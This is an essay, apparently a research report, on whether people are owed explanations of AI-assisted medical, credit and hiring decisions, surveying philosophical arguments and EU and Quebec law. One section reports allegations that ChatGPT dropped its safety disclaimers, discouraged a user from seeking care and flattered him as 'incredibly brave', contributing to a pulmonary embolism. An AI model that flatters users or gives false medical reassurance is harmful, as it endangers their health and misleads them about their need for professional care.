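When a doctor passes on an AI system's recommendation, the patient can reasonably leave some of the checking to her. She can judge better than he can whether the system suits his case and whether other evidence contradicts the recommendation. If she repeats the output without checking it, he loses this protection, perhaps without knowing it.

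### Chatbots with no doctor involved

A consumer chatbot usually involves no clinician with a duty of disclosure, so someone harmed by its advice may have to sue the company over its product. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes *Winters v. OpenAI* as reportedly the first lawsuit to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice. His account consists of allegations, and OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

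Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that Winters at first asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, mostly everyday questions. When he asked about a numb thigh in October 2024, the answer included advice to consult a healthcare provider. As he used ChatGPT more, these disclaimers became rarer and then disappeared. In June 2025 he had to stop a sermon because of severe dizziness. ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to keep resting in his recliner. On 13 July he had a massive pulmonary embolism, which his doctors attributed to lack of movement.

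According to the complaint, Winters challenged ChatGPT to explain why it had switched from discouraging medication to recommending it, and it answered that his nervous system had needed to stabilize first. He also repeatedly asked whether it was certain that he did not need professional care. If this is true, asking for reasons did not protect him, because the reasons came from the same source as the advice and were just as persuasive.

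Lange's conditions might have helped him more. By his own account the advice had changed direction, and people around him, including members of his church, were urging him to see a doctor. Both were grounds to stop deferring. But the complaint alleges that ChatGPT praised him as "incredibly brave" for choosing a path that most people did not understand, which would have made him less likely to listen to them. The emergency staff who saw him after the sermon had also told him he seemed stable. It is hard for someone ill and frightened to judge when to stop trusting a source, especially one that keeps reassuring him.

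One of his claims is failure to warn. Under California law, a manufacturer must warn consumers of dangers it knew or could have known about. The complaint calls inadequate a small label saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The label was accurate, but it didn't tell users how often the mistakes happened or in what kinds of cases. The complaint cites a later test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. In that test, ChatGPT Health missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies. A person deciding whether to stay at home would want to know that rate, which a general label about mistakes doesn't provide.

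### AI as a support for the patient's own reasoning

Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, argue that relying on AI can help people think for themselves. Someone buying a house consults websites, relatives and a lawyer, and people still consider the decision the buyer's. Allen and colleagues call this kind of help "epistemic scaffolding". They regard it as part of what makes a decision autonomous and think language models could provide it to patients.

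A patient who is embarrassed to take up a doctor's time with small questions could ask a model instead. The model could also help him turn a vague value, such as independence, into a preference between particular treatments. Allen and colleagues propose a consent process in which the doctor first discusses the patient's goals with him. The patient then talks to a clinically validated application at home, for as long as he likes. The application produces a report on his questions and anything he seems to have misunderstood, and the doctor goes through these with him before confirming his consent.

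Critics might object that a patient must keep checking what the model tells him, which defeats the purpose of relying on it. Allen and colleagues reply that people don't deliberately check every memory either, but they notice when one seems wrong, and experienced users can develop a similar sense for a model's answers. This is plausible for doctors, but less so for a patient who has only just heard of his disease and has little to compare the answers with. Such a patient would depend on the doctor's review at the end, which Winters did not have.

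The review may also miss one kind of error. Basu quotes Allen, Levy and Wilkinson's own warning that language models might subtly steer patients towards certain values. A patient who had picked up a preference this way would sincerely describe it as his own, so the doctor would have no obvious reason to question it. She could reduce the risk by asking what mattered to him before he used the application, and then about any change.

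Cohen's patient could use such an application even if he didn't want to hear why the system had recommended surgery. It could help him think about what incontinence would mean for his daily life and how much risk from the cancer he could tolerate. If the system had a good record with men like him, he could then accept its risk estimates and still decide for himself whether surgery was worth it.

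## The moral case for and against a right to an explanation

A patient can have good reason to follow an AI system's advice without asking for an explanation, and still be entitled to one if he asks. The United States has no general legal right to an explanation, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, but people there could still have a moral right that the law fails to protect. Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *Can large language models help solve the cost problem*, report a consensus that people have a moral right to have high-stakes automated decisions explained to them, though several philosophers disagree.

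A right to an explanation puts someone else under a duty to provide one, so explanations can be useful without anyone having a right to them. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, takes three conditions for a right from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden. Defenders of a right to an explanation disagree about which interest it protects, and so about what a person loses by not asking for one.

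### Speaking up for oneself

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for identifying teachers who performed poorly, and used its results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers could not find anyone to explain it. After some of her colleagues lost their jobs, maths teacher Sarah Bax asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

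Vredenburgh thinks such cases threaten people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence an institution's rules, plan to meet them, and challenge mistakes. This interest is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, because the institution either has power over them anyway or controls something they can hardly do without. The argument also applies where no computer is involved, as in Kafka's *The Trial*, where officials arrest and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge.

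Vredenburgh argues that people need more than evidence of wrongdoing, and that institutions should also say why they treat a factor as relevant. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that result alone, but most people would not have known what to make of it.

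Vredenburgh has fairly general explanations in mind. Institutions would have to state their main rules, the reasons for them and what people usually need to do to satisfy them, and provide free experts to help. Vredenburgh gives the example of an Australian government algorithm that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. It sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicized the method, people could correct the mistakes without learning how the algorithm had processed their own case. Similarly, a patient could receive every explanation that Vredenburgh thinks patients are owed and still not know why a system recommended surgery for him.

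On this argument, a person who does not ask for an explanation may miss a mistake he could have corrected. A fired teacher might lose a job she could have kept on appeal. The man with prostate cancer might have an operation he did not need because someone had entered the wrong tumour size.

### Continuing to trust

In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge (2022) start from consent. A company can tell a new customer roughly how its system works, but it cannot tell her what a system that keeps learning will later infer from her data, so her consent is incomplete when she gives it. Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, Kim and Routledge argue that a company that asks for consent on these terms is inviting her to trust it, much as someone who makes a promise does. The company's readiness to explain itself afterwards gives her evidence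 that she can trust it.

They derive two rights from this. One is the right of people whom the system has harmed or wronged to a "remedial explanation". In 2019 Jamie Hansson and her husband applied for the Apple Card, and his credit limit was twenty times higher than hers, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Customer service blamed the algorithm. To remedy such a case, the company has to find out what happened and who was responsible, and a genuine apology would include that explanation.

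People also have a right to an "updating explanation" on request, even if nothing has gone wrong. Trust should change with the evidence, and a customer who had good reason to trust a company when she signed up may no longer have one. Kim and Routledge compare her to a patient whose surgeon removes tissue that later turns out to be useful for research. Consent to the operation did not cover research on the tissue, so the patient should be able to refuse it.

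Someone who never asks for an update keeps trusting the company based on old evidence. But she still benefits if the company is ready to answer questions, because expecting them gives it a reason to behave well.

Independent tests may be better evidence of a company's trustworthiness than its explanations, since a company can write a reassuring explanation of a bad system. The argument is also weaker for a single operation, which Kim and Routledge think a doctor can usually describe fairly completely in advance. It would be stronger if the man chose surveillance and a system that was still learning recalculated his risk every six months.

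### Planning a life

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) imagines GOV-1, a system that selects candidates for every government job. No human team could choose better, the public trusts it, and rejected applicants can have a decision made without AI. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire. So a student who wants a government career cannot tell whether to aim for high grades or a year abroad, or whether she was wrong to give up her role in the student union for an extra maths credit.

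Vaassen concludes that even a reliable and fair system can undermine people's autonomy if they cannot find out how to affect its decisions. They need to know which changes in the input would reliably change the output. A student who doesn't ask about this long before she applies may spend years preparing in the wrong way.

Vaassen acknowledges that telling her has drawbacks. If students learn that GOV-1 rewards debating, some will join debate clubs only to improve their chances, and membership will be a weaker sign of ability. If GOV-1 favours graduates of expensive universities, publishing that fact mostly helps people who can afford the fees.

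Knowing what a medical system bases its output on may help a patient plan, even though he often cannot change factors such as his age. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that there is a right to an explanation, but points out that someone who knows he was refused health insurance because of an existing illness can look for a different insurer.

### Having reasons to act on

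Jongepier and Keymolen, in *Explanation and agency*, base the right on deliberative agency, the ability to form judgments and carry out plans for one's own reasons. People need knowledge to do this, but they have a right to it only when it matters to something central in their lives and some other person or institution is responsible for providing it. For example, a patient has a right to know why his doctor wants to operate, but a driver has no right to be told that a roundabout is closed.

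A patient deciding whether to accept an AI recommendation needs reasons more than causes. If someone orders a vegetarian meal and explains that his parents were vegetarians, he has given a cause. If he says that eating less meat reduces emissions, he has given a reason that someone else can weigh. Similarly, a technical account of how software processed a scan describes what caused the recommendation, but it may not help the patient decide about surgery.

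Jongepier and Keymolen compare withholding an explanation to lying. A borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan deprives the lender of a real choice, because she did not agree to give her money away. They think a doctor who ignores a patient's request for reasons can also deprive the patient of a choice. The comparison fits less well when a patient has declined to hear the reasons, because he has no false belief and knows there is more to hear. He gives up some reasons he could have weighed, but this may not matter much if he already knows enough to decide.

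They also defend a "symmetry thesis", which holds that a decision does not call for more explanation just because a machine made it. If an overworked doctor phones a patient and tells him that he has heart trouble and needs surgery, but gives no reasons, this seems as bad as an unexplained output from a computer. And people always chose the computer's data and decided to use it, so they can be asked for their reasons.

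*Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives three grounds for examining algorithmic decisions more closely than human ones. One algorithm may decide thousands of cases in the same way. A lawyer can cross-examine an official but not an algorithm. And when an algorithm produces a score, testers can find out exactly what would have moved it past the threshold. These are good reasons for extra scrutiny, but they do not refute the symmetry thesis, which is only the claim that automation makes no difference in itself.

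Treating human and AI advice alike can also weaken the patient's claim to an explanation. If a young doctor may act on a trusted mentor's advice without quite understanding it, as in Cohen's example, perhaps she may also act on the advice of a well-tested system she cannot explain.

### Whether anyone can give the explanation

Taylor argues that these defences often require something that nobody can provide. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The applicant then knows what made the difference, but not whether the decision was fair. The bank might use loan history because it shows whether people borrow responsibly, or only because it correlates with wealth. To judge the decision, the applicant needs to know why loan history counts.

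It may be impossible to find out even what made the difference to a complex system's decision. Taylor also thinks it is a mistake to ask an automated system for its reasons, as it would be to ask a cloud why it rained. Even if explanations were available, a right to them would require banks, hospitals and schools to disclose far more than anyone ever demanded of actuaries or bank managers. Taylor would instead judge automated systems by their outcomes, so a system that consistently favoured the rich would be objectionable however it reached its decisions.

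The size of the technical obstacle depends on the system. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) calls an explanation informative if it leaves users with a less complex set of possibilities for how the system works than the decision alone would, so ruling out a few possibilities is not enough. The paper proves that several common kinds of explanation fail this test when users know almost nothing about the system. They pass it when users know, for example, that small changes to the input cannot change the output sharply. Developers can make explanations more useful by choosing systems with such properties. They would still have to check that an explanation reflects what the system did, and researchers measure this in many different ways, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

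Taylor's point about reasons can also be answered, because a bank employee decided to let the system use loan history, or at least to use the system, and can say why. Taylor replies that companies often keep such reasons secret as well, but they choose to do so, and a right to an explanation could forbid it. Requiring explanations is also less radical than Taylor suggests, since US lenders must already give the main reasons for refusing credit.

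Judging outcomes works well for fairness across a population but much less well for autonomy. For example, GOV-1 has excellent outcomes, but the student still doesn't know what to study. Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve the purposes for which people wanted explanations.

Testing is a more attractive alternative to explanation in medicine, because researchers can measure whether patients do better. Da Silva, in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that doctors may use at least lower-risk systems that nobody can explain if the systems pass rigorous performance tests and a regulator reviews them. Da Silva notes that researchers have found bias in an unexplainable system without first explaining it. This is a good argument against banning such systems, but it does not show that a patient who asks why his doctor recommends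 surgery should get only the system's test results.

### Whether something else would work better

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that such a right is usually superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from it. They apply this to explanations of both single decisions and whole systems. They also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar policies in other areas.

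The objection about double standards does not affect Vredenburgh's argument, which covers any opaque bureaucracy, though this breadth makes the right more expensive to provide. An explanation might be superfluous if a rejected applicant can have a person decide the case again, since he may then get the job without ever learning what went wrong. But Vredenburgh points out that an appeals process is no use to people who don't know whether they should appeal, and someone who gets the job on appeal may still not know how to qualify for the next one.

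Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Their conclusion seems too quick, because nobody knows beforehand which cases these will be. Alfano (2023), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, describes the ability to get a bad decision reversed as a "modally robust" good, meaning that a person has the benefit across many ways things might turn out. Being able to get an explanation may be valuable in the same way, even to someone who never needs one.

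Institutions could avoid most of the cost of explaining decisions by giving detailed explanations only on request or when there is evidence of unfairness, which weakens the objection that such explanations are rarely needed. Language models might reduce the cost further, although they can produce convincing reasons that played no part in the decision.

### Accuracy as the price

Cordasco and Véliz, in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue against basing a general right to an explanation on self-advocacy. To help people advocate for themselves, an explanation must be reliable, meaning it tracks the truth, and they must be able to check it independently. Cordasco and Véliz argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy in "open-ended" decisions, where the decision-maker must discover the criteria instead of fixing them in advance.

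A welfare office can calculate a benefit from published rules. A committee choosing between research proposals, however, partly learns what it is looking for by reading them, and some of its best judgments may be hard to put into words. It would probably choose worse if it could use only reasons that applicants could check. Cordasco and Véliz think the same trade-off affects people and AI systems, but that institutions still sometimes owe detailed explanations for the sake of legality, fairness or trust.

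*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) disputes the common belief that explainable models must be less accurate. It argues that a model can become more accurate when its developers build explanation into how it makes predictions. This is encouraging for tasks with a known right answer, but it is less clear that it helps the committee, which has no known right answers to check its decisions against.

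Vredenburgh could instead accept some loss of accuracy. On Vredenburgh's view, when the stakes are high and an institution is imposing harms or distributing things people are entitled to, it must not use a procedure that leaves them unable to understand how to meet its rules. That seems right for punishment, where a small gain in accuracy would not justify a secret rule.

Choosing a treatment is open-ended partly because the criteria for a good choice depend on the patient. An explanation might improve that choice by showing him that the system's aim differs from his. If so, the conflict that Cordasco and Véliz describe would be weaker in medicine than in hiring.

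### Advice that a person can refuse

The man with prostate cancer can refuse surgery, whereas Bax's colleagues could not refuse to be fired, and this difference weakens some of the arguments for a right to an explanation. It weakens Vredenburgh's most, because that argument depends on institutions that people cannot avoid. A sick man can hardly avoid medicine altogether, but he can reject one recommendation or see another doctor. Vaassen's argument is also weaker here, because a man who is free to ignore the system's output doesn't need to know how to change it.

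But refusing a recommendation can be expensive. If an insurer pays only for the treatment that the system recommended, a man who cannot afford surveillance himself is under nearly as much pressure as if the insurer had decided for him. Some medical systems also make or shape decisions that patients cannot refuse, such as how to rank them for a scarce organ. Those patients have the same interest as a job applicant in knowing which factors count and in correcting mistakes.

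Jongepier and Keymolen's argument is, if anything, stronger for a recommendation than for a decision already made. Someone who has already lost his job can use an explanation to appeal or to plan, but a patient who gets a recommendation still has to make the main decision and needs reasons to base it on. His freedom to refuse is little use if he has no idea whether he should. Kim and Routledge's argument depends less on whether the patient can refuse than on whether he will keep relying on the system.

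### Whether a person can waive the right

If the right protects only its holder, there seems to be no reason the holder can't waive it. Vredenburgh recognizes that people have other things to do than study the institutions that affect them.

But declining one explanation is different from giving up the right to explanations. In version A, the man declines to hear why the system recommended surgery, and he can change his mind the next day. A patient who signs away all future explanations when he registers at a hospital gives up much more, even if he would never have asked for one. If something later seems wrong, he can no longer demand an explanation, and the hospital loses a reason to be ready with one. Kim and Routledge call it naive to trust a company permanently because compensation is assured if things go wrong. On their account, a permanent waiver would remove part of what made it reasonable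 to trust the company.

Other people may also have an interest in whether a patient asks for an explanation. Suppose a faulty system recommends the wrong treatment to five patients, and any of them who hears an explanation will notice the fault. If each of the other four has a 20% chance of asking, there is a 59% chance that at least one of them will. If the first patient asks too, someone is certain to discover the fault. If the fault affects fifty patients, at least one of the other forty-nine will almost certainly ask, so the first patient's waiver makes no practical difference. But if each patient has only a 2% chance of asking, the chance that at least one of the others will is about 63% with fifty affected patients and 8% with five.

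These rates are invented, and real patients would miss many faults. Still, one person's waiver harms others most when a fault is rare and few other patients ask for an explanation. A hospital that persuades all its patients to sign a waiver does far more harm than one patient who would rather not hear the explanation.

This doesn't justify making him listen, because someone else can examine the explanation. His doctor could check it, or the hospital could collect explanations from many cases and look for patterns, as Vredenburgh's free experts would. Kim and Routledge suggest giving a trusted third party, such as the government, a right to an explanation. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk wants explanations of government algorithms to help the public scrutinize the state's power, instead of serving only the individuals they affect. If the public has its own claim to an explanation, a patient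 cannot waive it, just as a diner who doesn't care about hygiene cannot excuse a restaurant from inspection.

A right to an explanation that people must ask for is also of little use to the man in version C, who doesn't know there was a system to ask about.

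## Legal rights to an explanation

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that computers make or influence, but usually only if they ask. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, covers decisions that a system effectively makes alone. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right that also covers decisions people make with a system's help. Neither right fits the man with prostate cancer well, partly because legislators were thinking mainly of institutions that refuse people things.

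### Decisions that a system makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats the article as a general prohibition, so a company can break it even if the person never complains.

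There are three exceptions. A company may let a system decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents (article 22(2)(c)). Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people can withdraw it at any time. Someone who stays silent or leaves a pre-ticked box ticked has not consented.

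The rules for health data are stricter. A hospital could not rely on the contract exception to let a system decide alone, from medical records, which patients get surgery. It would need either each patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

When people consent to an automated decision, the company must still let them have a human step in, give their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble that helps courts interpret the regulation but has no binding force of its own. Some scholars concluded that the GDPR contained no right to have a particular decision explained. Others found one in article 15(1)(h), which lets people ask whether a company makes automated decisions about them and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

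A company cannot avoid these rules by having an employee click "approve" on every output. The EU's data protection authorities advise that a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The doctor in Cohen's case would meet this test if she examined the man and thought for herself about surveillance.

### When a score counts as the decision

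SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, because it considered these a trade secret. It also argued that article 22 did not apply to it, since it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions.

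In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, the Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused loans to consumers whose scores were too low.

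The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could ask the lender for the logic behind the score, but the lender usually wouldn't know it, and SCHUFA, which has that information, would have no duty to explain. The ruling puts that duty on SCHUFA.

The Court did not define how much reliance counts as strong. A lender that turns down nearly everyone below a cut-off clearly relies strongly on the score, while one that treats it as a minor factor presumably doesn't. Many medical systems fall in between. If a doctor nearly always adopts a system's recommendation, a patient could argue that the output is already the decision, regardless of who signs the notes.

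A court might hesitate to accept this. *SCHUFA* concerned contracts, and the man with prostate cancer makes the final decision himself, so the recommendation may not affect him as a refused loan affects a borrower. If a court did accept the argument, the hospital would normally need his explicit consent to use the system in this way, because the system used his health data. Version C would then be a clear breach rather than an omission that may be lawful. He would have a stronger case against an insurer that refused to pay for surveillance because the system had recommended surgery, since the insurer's decision would be much more like the lender's.

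### What the explanation must contain

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had infringed the GDPR. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the company had failed to provide meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or at least to explain adequately why it couldn't. Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* reports that the company gave only limited explanations. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, and CK went back to court.

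In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to produce a result such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easy to access. According to Data Protection Hub's summary of the ruling, the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a full description of every step is enough. The court linked the right to an explanation to the right to contest a decision, which people cannot use effectively if they don't know what the decision was based on.

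They also suggested that a company could explain a result by telling the person how far a change in their data would have changed it. Suppose the operator required a score of 600 and CK scored 570. The company could tell her that her three changes of address had lowered her score, and that with only one she would have scored 610. She could then check whether it had her addresses right. She still wouldn't know why moving house should count against anyone, which was Taylor's complaint about explanations of this kind.

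The words "actually applied" mean that a plausible account does not meet the Court's standard if it does not match what the system did. The information that CK received suggested that her credit was good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. The standard should also rule out reasons that a chatbot composes afterwards if they played no part in the result. The holding makes no exception for opaque systems. A hospital that did not understand how its own system worked might still be able to vary a patient's age or tumour size and report how the output changed, but it would have to be sure that this account was accurate.

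Companies can still protect trade secrets, but they cannot decide for themselves what to withhold. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's in each case. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would endanger a trade secret. *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, published by datenschutz notizen, describes that provision, section 4(6) of the Austrian data protection act, as illegal under EU law.

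### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organization bases a decision about them on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. On request, the organization must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The law firm Osborne Clarke provides the full wording in its consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

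Article 86 covers AI-assisted decisions because it does not require the system to have acted alone. How much the human contributes also matters less under the Act than under the GDPR. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose determines whether it counts as high-risk, regardless of human involvement.

But the explanation may be less detailed than the one CK was entitled to. A bank could say that it refused a loan mainly because the applicant's score was below its threshold. That describes the system's role and the main element of the decision without revealing why the score was low. Article 86's wording leaves room for an applicant to argue that such an explanation is hardly meaningful. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR would take precedence for a decision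 that a system makes alone.

Two other provisions require organizations to act without a request. Under article 26(11), organizations that use the listed high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the staff who oversee them to keep in mind that they may trust the output too much or without thinking, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. This provision is meant to help the overseer, and it gives patients no right to be told about the risk or whether their doctor resisted it.

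### Which medical systems the right reaches

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. It can have one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants or scoring people's credit. Or it can be a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of this second route. Article 86 covers only the Annex III uses, except critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply.

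Article 86 does not cover most AI that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients. It applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but software intended for choosing a treatment is normally a medical device, and the EU's medical device laws are in Annex I. So the man with prostate cancer could not use article 86 to find out why the system favoured surgery, however much his doctor relied on it. Article 26(11) has the same limit, so it would not entitle him to a notice either. Only article 14, which applies to high-risk systems under both annexes, would cover his case, and it would benefit his doctor.

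Annex III does include some uses connected with health:

- Systems that public authorities use, or that others use on their behalf, to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public services, including healthcare.
- Systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.
- Systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for dispatching emergency services, or triage emergency patients.

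These are mostly decisions about who gets care, how soon and at what price. A person whom a system placed at the back of an emergency queue could ask for an explanation, but by then their place in the queue would no longer matter. It is less clear whether the right applies when an insurer pays only for the recommended treatment, because a private insurer that refuses to cover surveillance is not setting a price and may not be assessing risk as the Act defines it.

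Some software could fall into both categories, such as a triage tool that is also a medical device. The EU's 2026 amendments cover this overlap and specify which safety assessment the maker must follow. Article 86 does not exclude a system merely because it is also a device, so the patient would probably keep the right to an explanation.

Even a broader Annex III might not have helped the man. Article 86 applies to a decision by the organization that uses the system, and his doctor only made a recommendation. It also requires the person to consider the decision harmful, so a patient who is content with the advice has no claim until he changes his mind, which may be after the operation.

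### What the 2026 amendments postponed

Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, therefore postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a later chapter, and the regulation doesn't mention it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates.

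| Provision | Uses listed in Annex III | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86, explanation on request | 2 August 2026 formally, but probably 2 December 2027 in practice | Not covered |
| Article 26(11), notice | 2 December 2027 | Not covered |
| Article 14(4)(b), awareness of automation bias | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The formal start date of article 86 is misleading because the right covers "high-risk" systems, and article 6(2), which makes the uses in Annex III high-risk, has been delayed until December 2027. If a bank refuses an applicant a loan in autumn 2026, the applicant could argue that article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and that the list already exists. The bank could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk yet.

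The bank has another argument, based on article 111(2), that seems to settle the matter in its favour. The Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date only if their design later changes significantly. An unchanged credit-scoring system could therefore stay outside article 86 well after 2027, and so could new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. In the meantime, the loan applicant has a better claim under the GDPR, supported by *SCHUFA* if the bank relied strongly on the score.

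Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that medical devices remain in the high-risk regime. But the European Union gave the Commission power to limit some requirements, including those in article 14, where product laws already protect people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which ones, so doctors using medical devices might end up with a different version of that article's rule about automation bias.

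The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing article 22's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The draft would keep the explicit-consent exception and clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. This proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments and has not become law. Kowalski reported in August 2026 that it was still before the European Parliament, and the German security company usd expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

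### Reasons on request in Quebec

Quebec gives people a more direct right to reasons. Since September 2023, a business that uses personal information to make a decision exclusively by automated means must tell the person so no later than when it announces the decision. If the person asks, the business must disclose the personal information it used and "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters" that led to the decision. It must also give the person a chance to comment to an employee who can review the decision. Public bodies have similar duties.

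Quebec does not prohibit decisions based exclusively on automated processing, so a business needs no special exception to make them. The right to an explanation applies however minor the decision, so someone could use it to ask about a small discount as well as a mortgage. But the word "exclusively" leaves out most medical advice, since a doctor who considers an AI system's output and then makes her own recommendation has not decided by automated means alone. The Quebec statute is narrower than article 86 on this point, and it has no provision that, like the *SCHUFA* ruling, would treat an influential score as the decision.

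The law sensibly separates notice from reasons. People learn without asking that a machine made the decision, and can then choose whether to hear why. In the terms of the prostate case, this moves them from version C to version B.

### Rights to ask and duties to tell

Doctors must disclose serious risks without being asked, whereas a lender can wait for a request before explaining an automated decision in detail. Suppose an automated system refuses a loan to a woman in Germany, and a surgeon later operates on her without mentioning a serious risk. She doesn't ask about either. If the lender has given her the notices that the GDPR requires, it has done nothing wrong by not explaining the refusal in detail, and she can still request an explanation. The surgeon has breached a duty even though she didn't ask, because she didn't expressly waive the information.

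This difference is easy to justify for a refused loan, since many borrowers will not want to contest the outcome. It is harder to justify for an AI recommendation, because the patient still has to decide whether to accept it. Organizations normally have up to a month to answer a request under the GDPR, so a hospital could meet the deadline but explain the recommendation only after the surgeon had removed the man's prostate.

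European law requires some disclosures even when nobody asks for them. Organizations that make solely automated decisions must say so when they collect a person's data, and must include meaningful information about the logic involved. Since August 2026, makers of chatbots have had to ensure that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. As Kowalski describes them, the Commission's guidelines on that rule exclude AI responses that another person passes on. The doctor in version C does something close to this, so the rule would help someone who consulted a chatbot at home but not a patient whose doctor had consulted one.

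A doctor in the EU therefore cannot treat a patient's failure to request an explanation as proof that he was adequately informed. If the system's aim or its poor record with older men is material under her country's medical law, she has to tell him about it even if he never sent the hospital a request. A patient who waives information in the consulting room releases his doctor from telling him certain things, but he keeps his right under the GDPR to ask the hospital about its use of his data.

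### Agreeing in advance never to ask

Suppose a bank offers a cheaper loan to customers who promise never to ask how its system scored them. A customer accepts. The system later cuts her credit limit, and when she asks how it scored her, the bank points to her promise.

The bank would probably have to answer her. Under the GDPR, a company can refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive, and withhold material to protect other people's rights. Legislators can also restrict the right for certain public purposes. A private promise is not among these grounds. The AI Act is more explicit: article 86(2) allows exceptions only where they follow from EU or national law. This conclusion is an inference from the texts, since neither *SCHUFA* nor *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* involved such a promise.

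Even if the customer had explicitly consented to the bank's automated decisions, consent under article 22(2)(c) only permits the system to decide. People who give that consent, among others, have the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, and the Court of Justice tied the explanation to the ability to use those rights. If consent removed the explanation, the customer could still contest the cut but would have to guess what was wrong with it.

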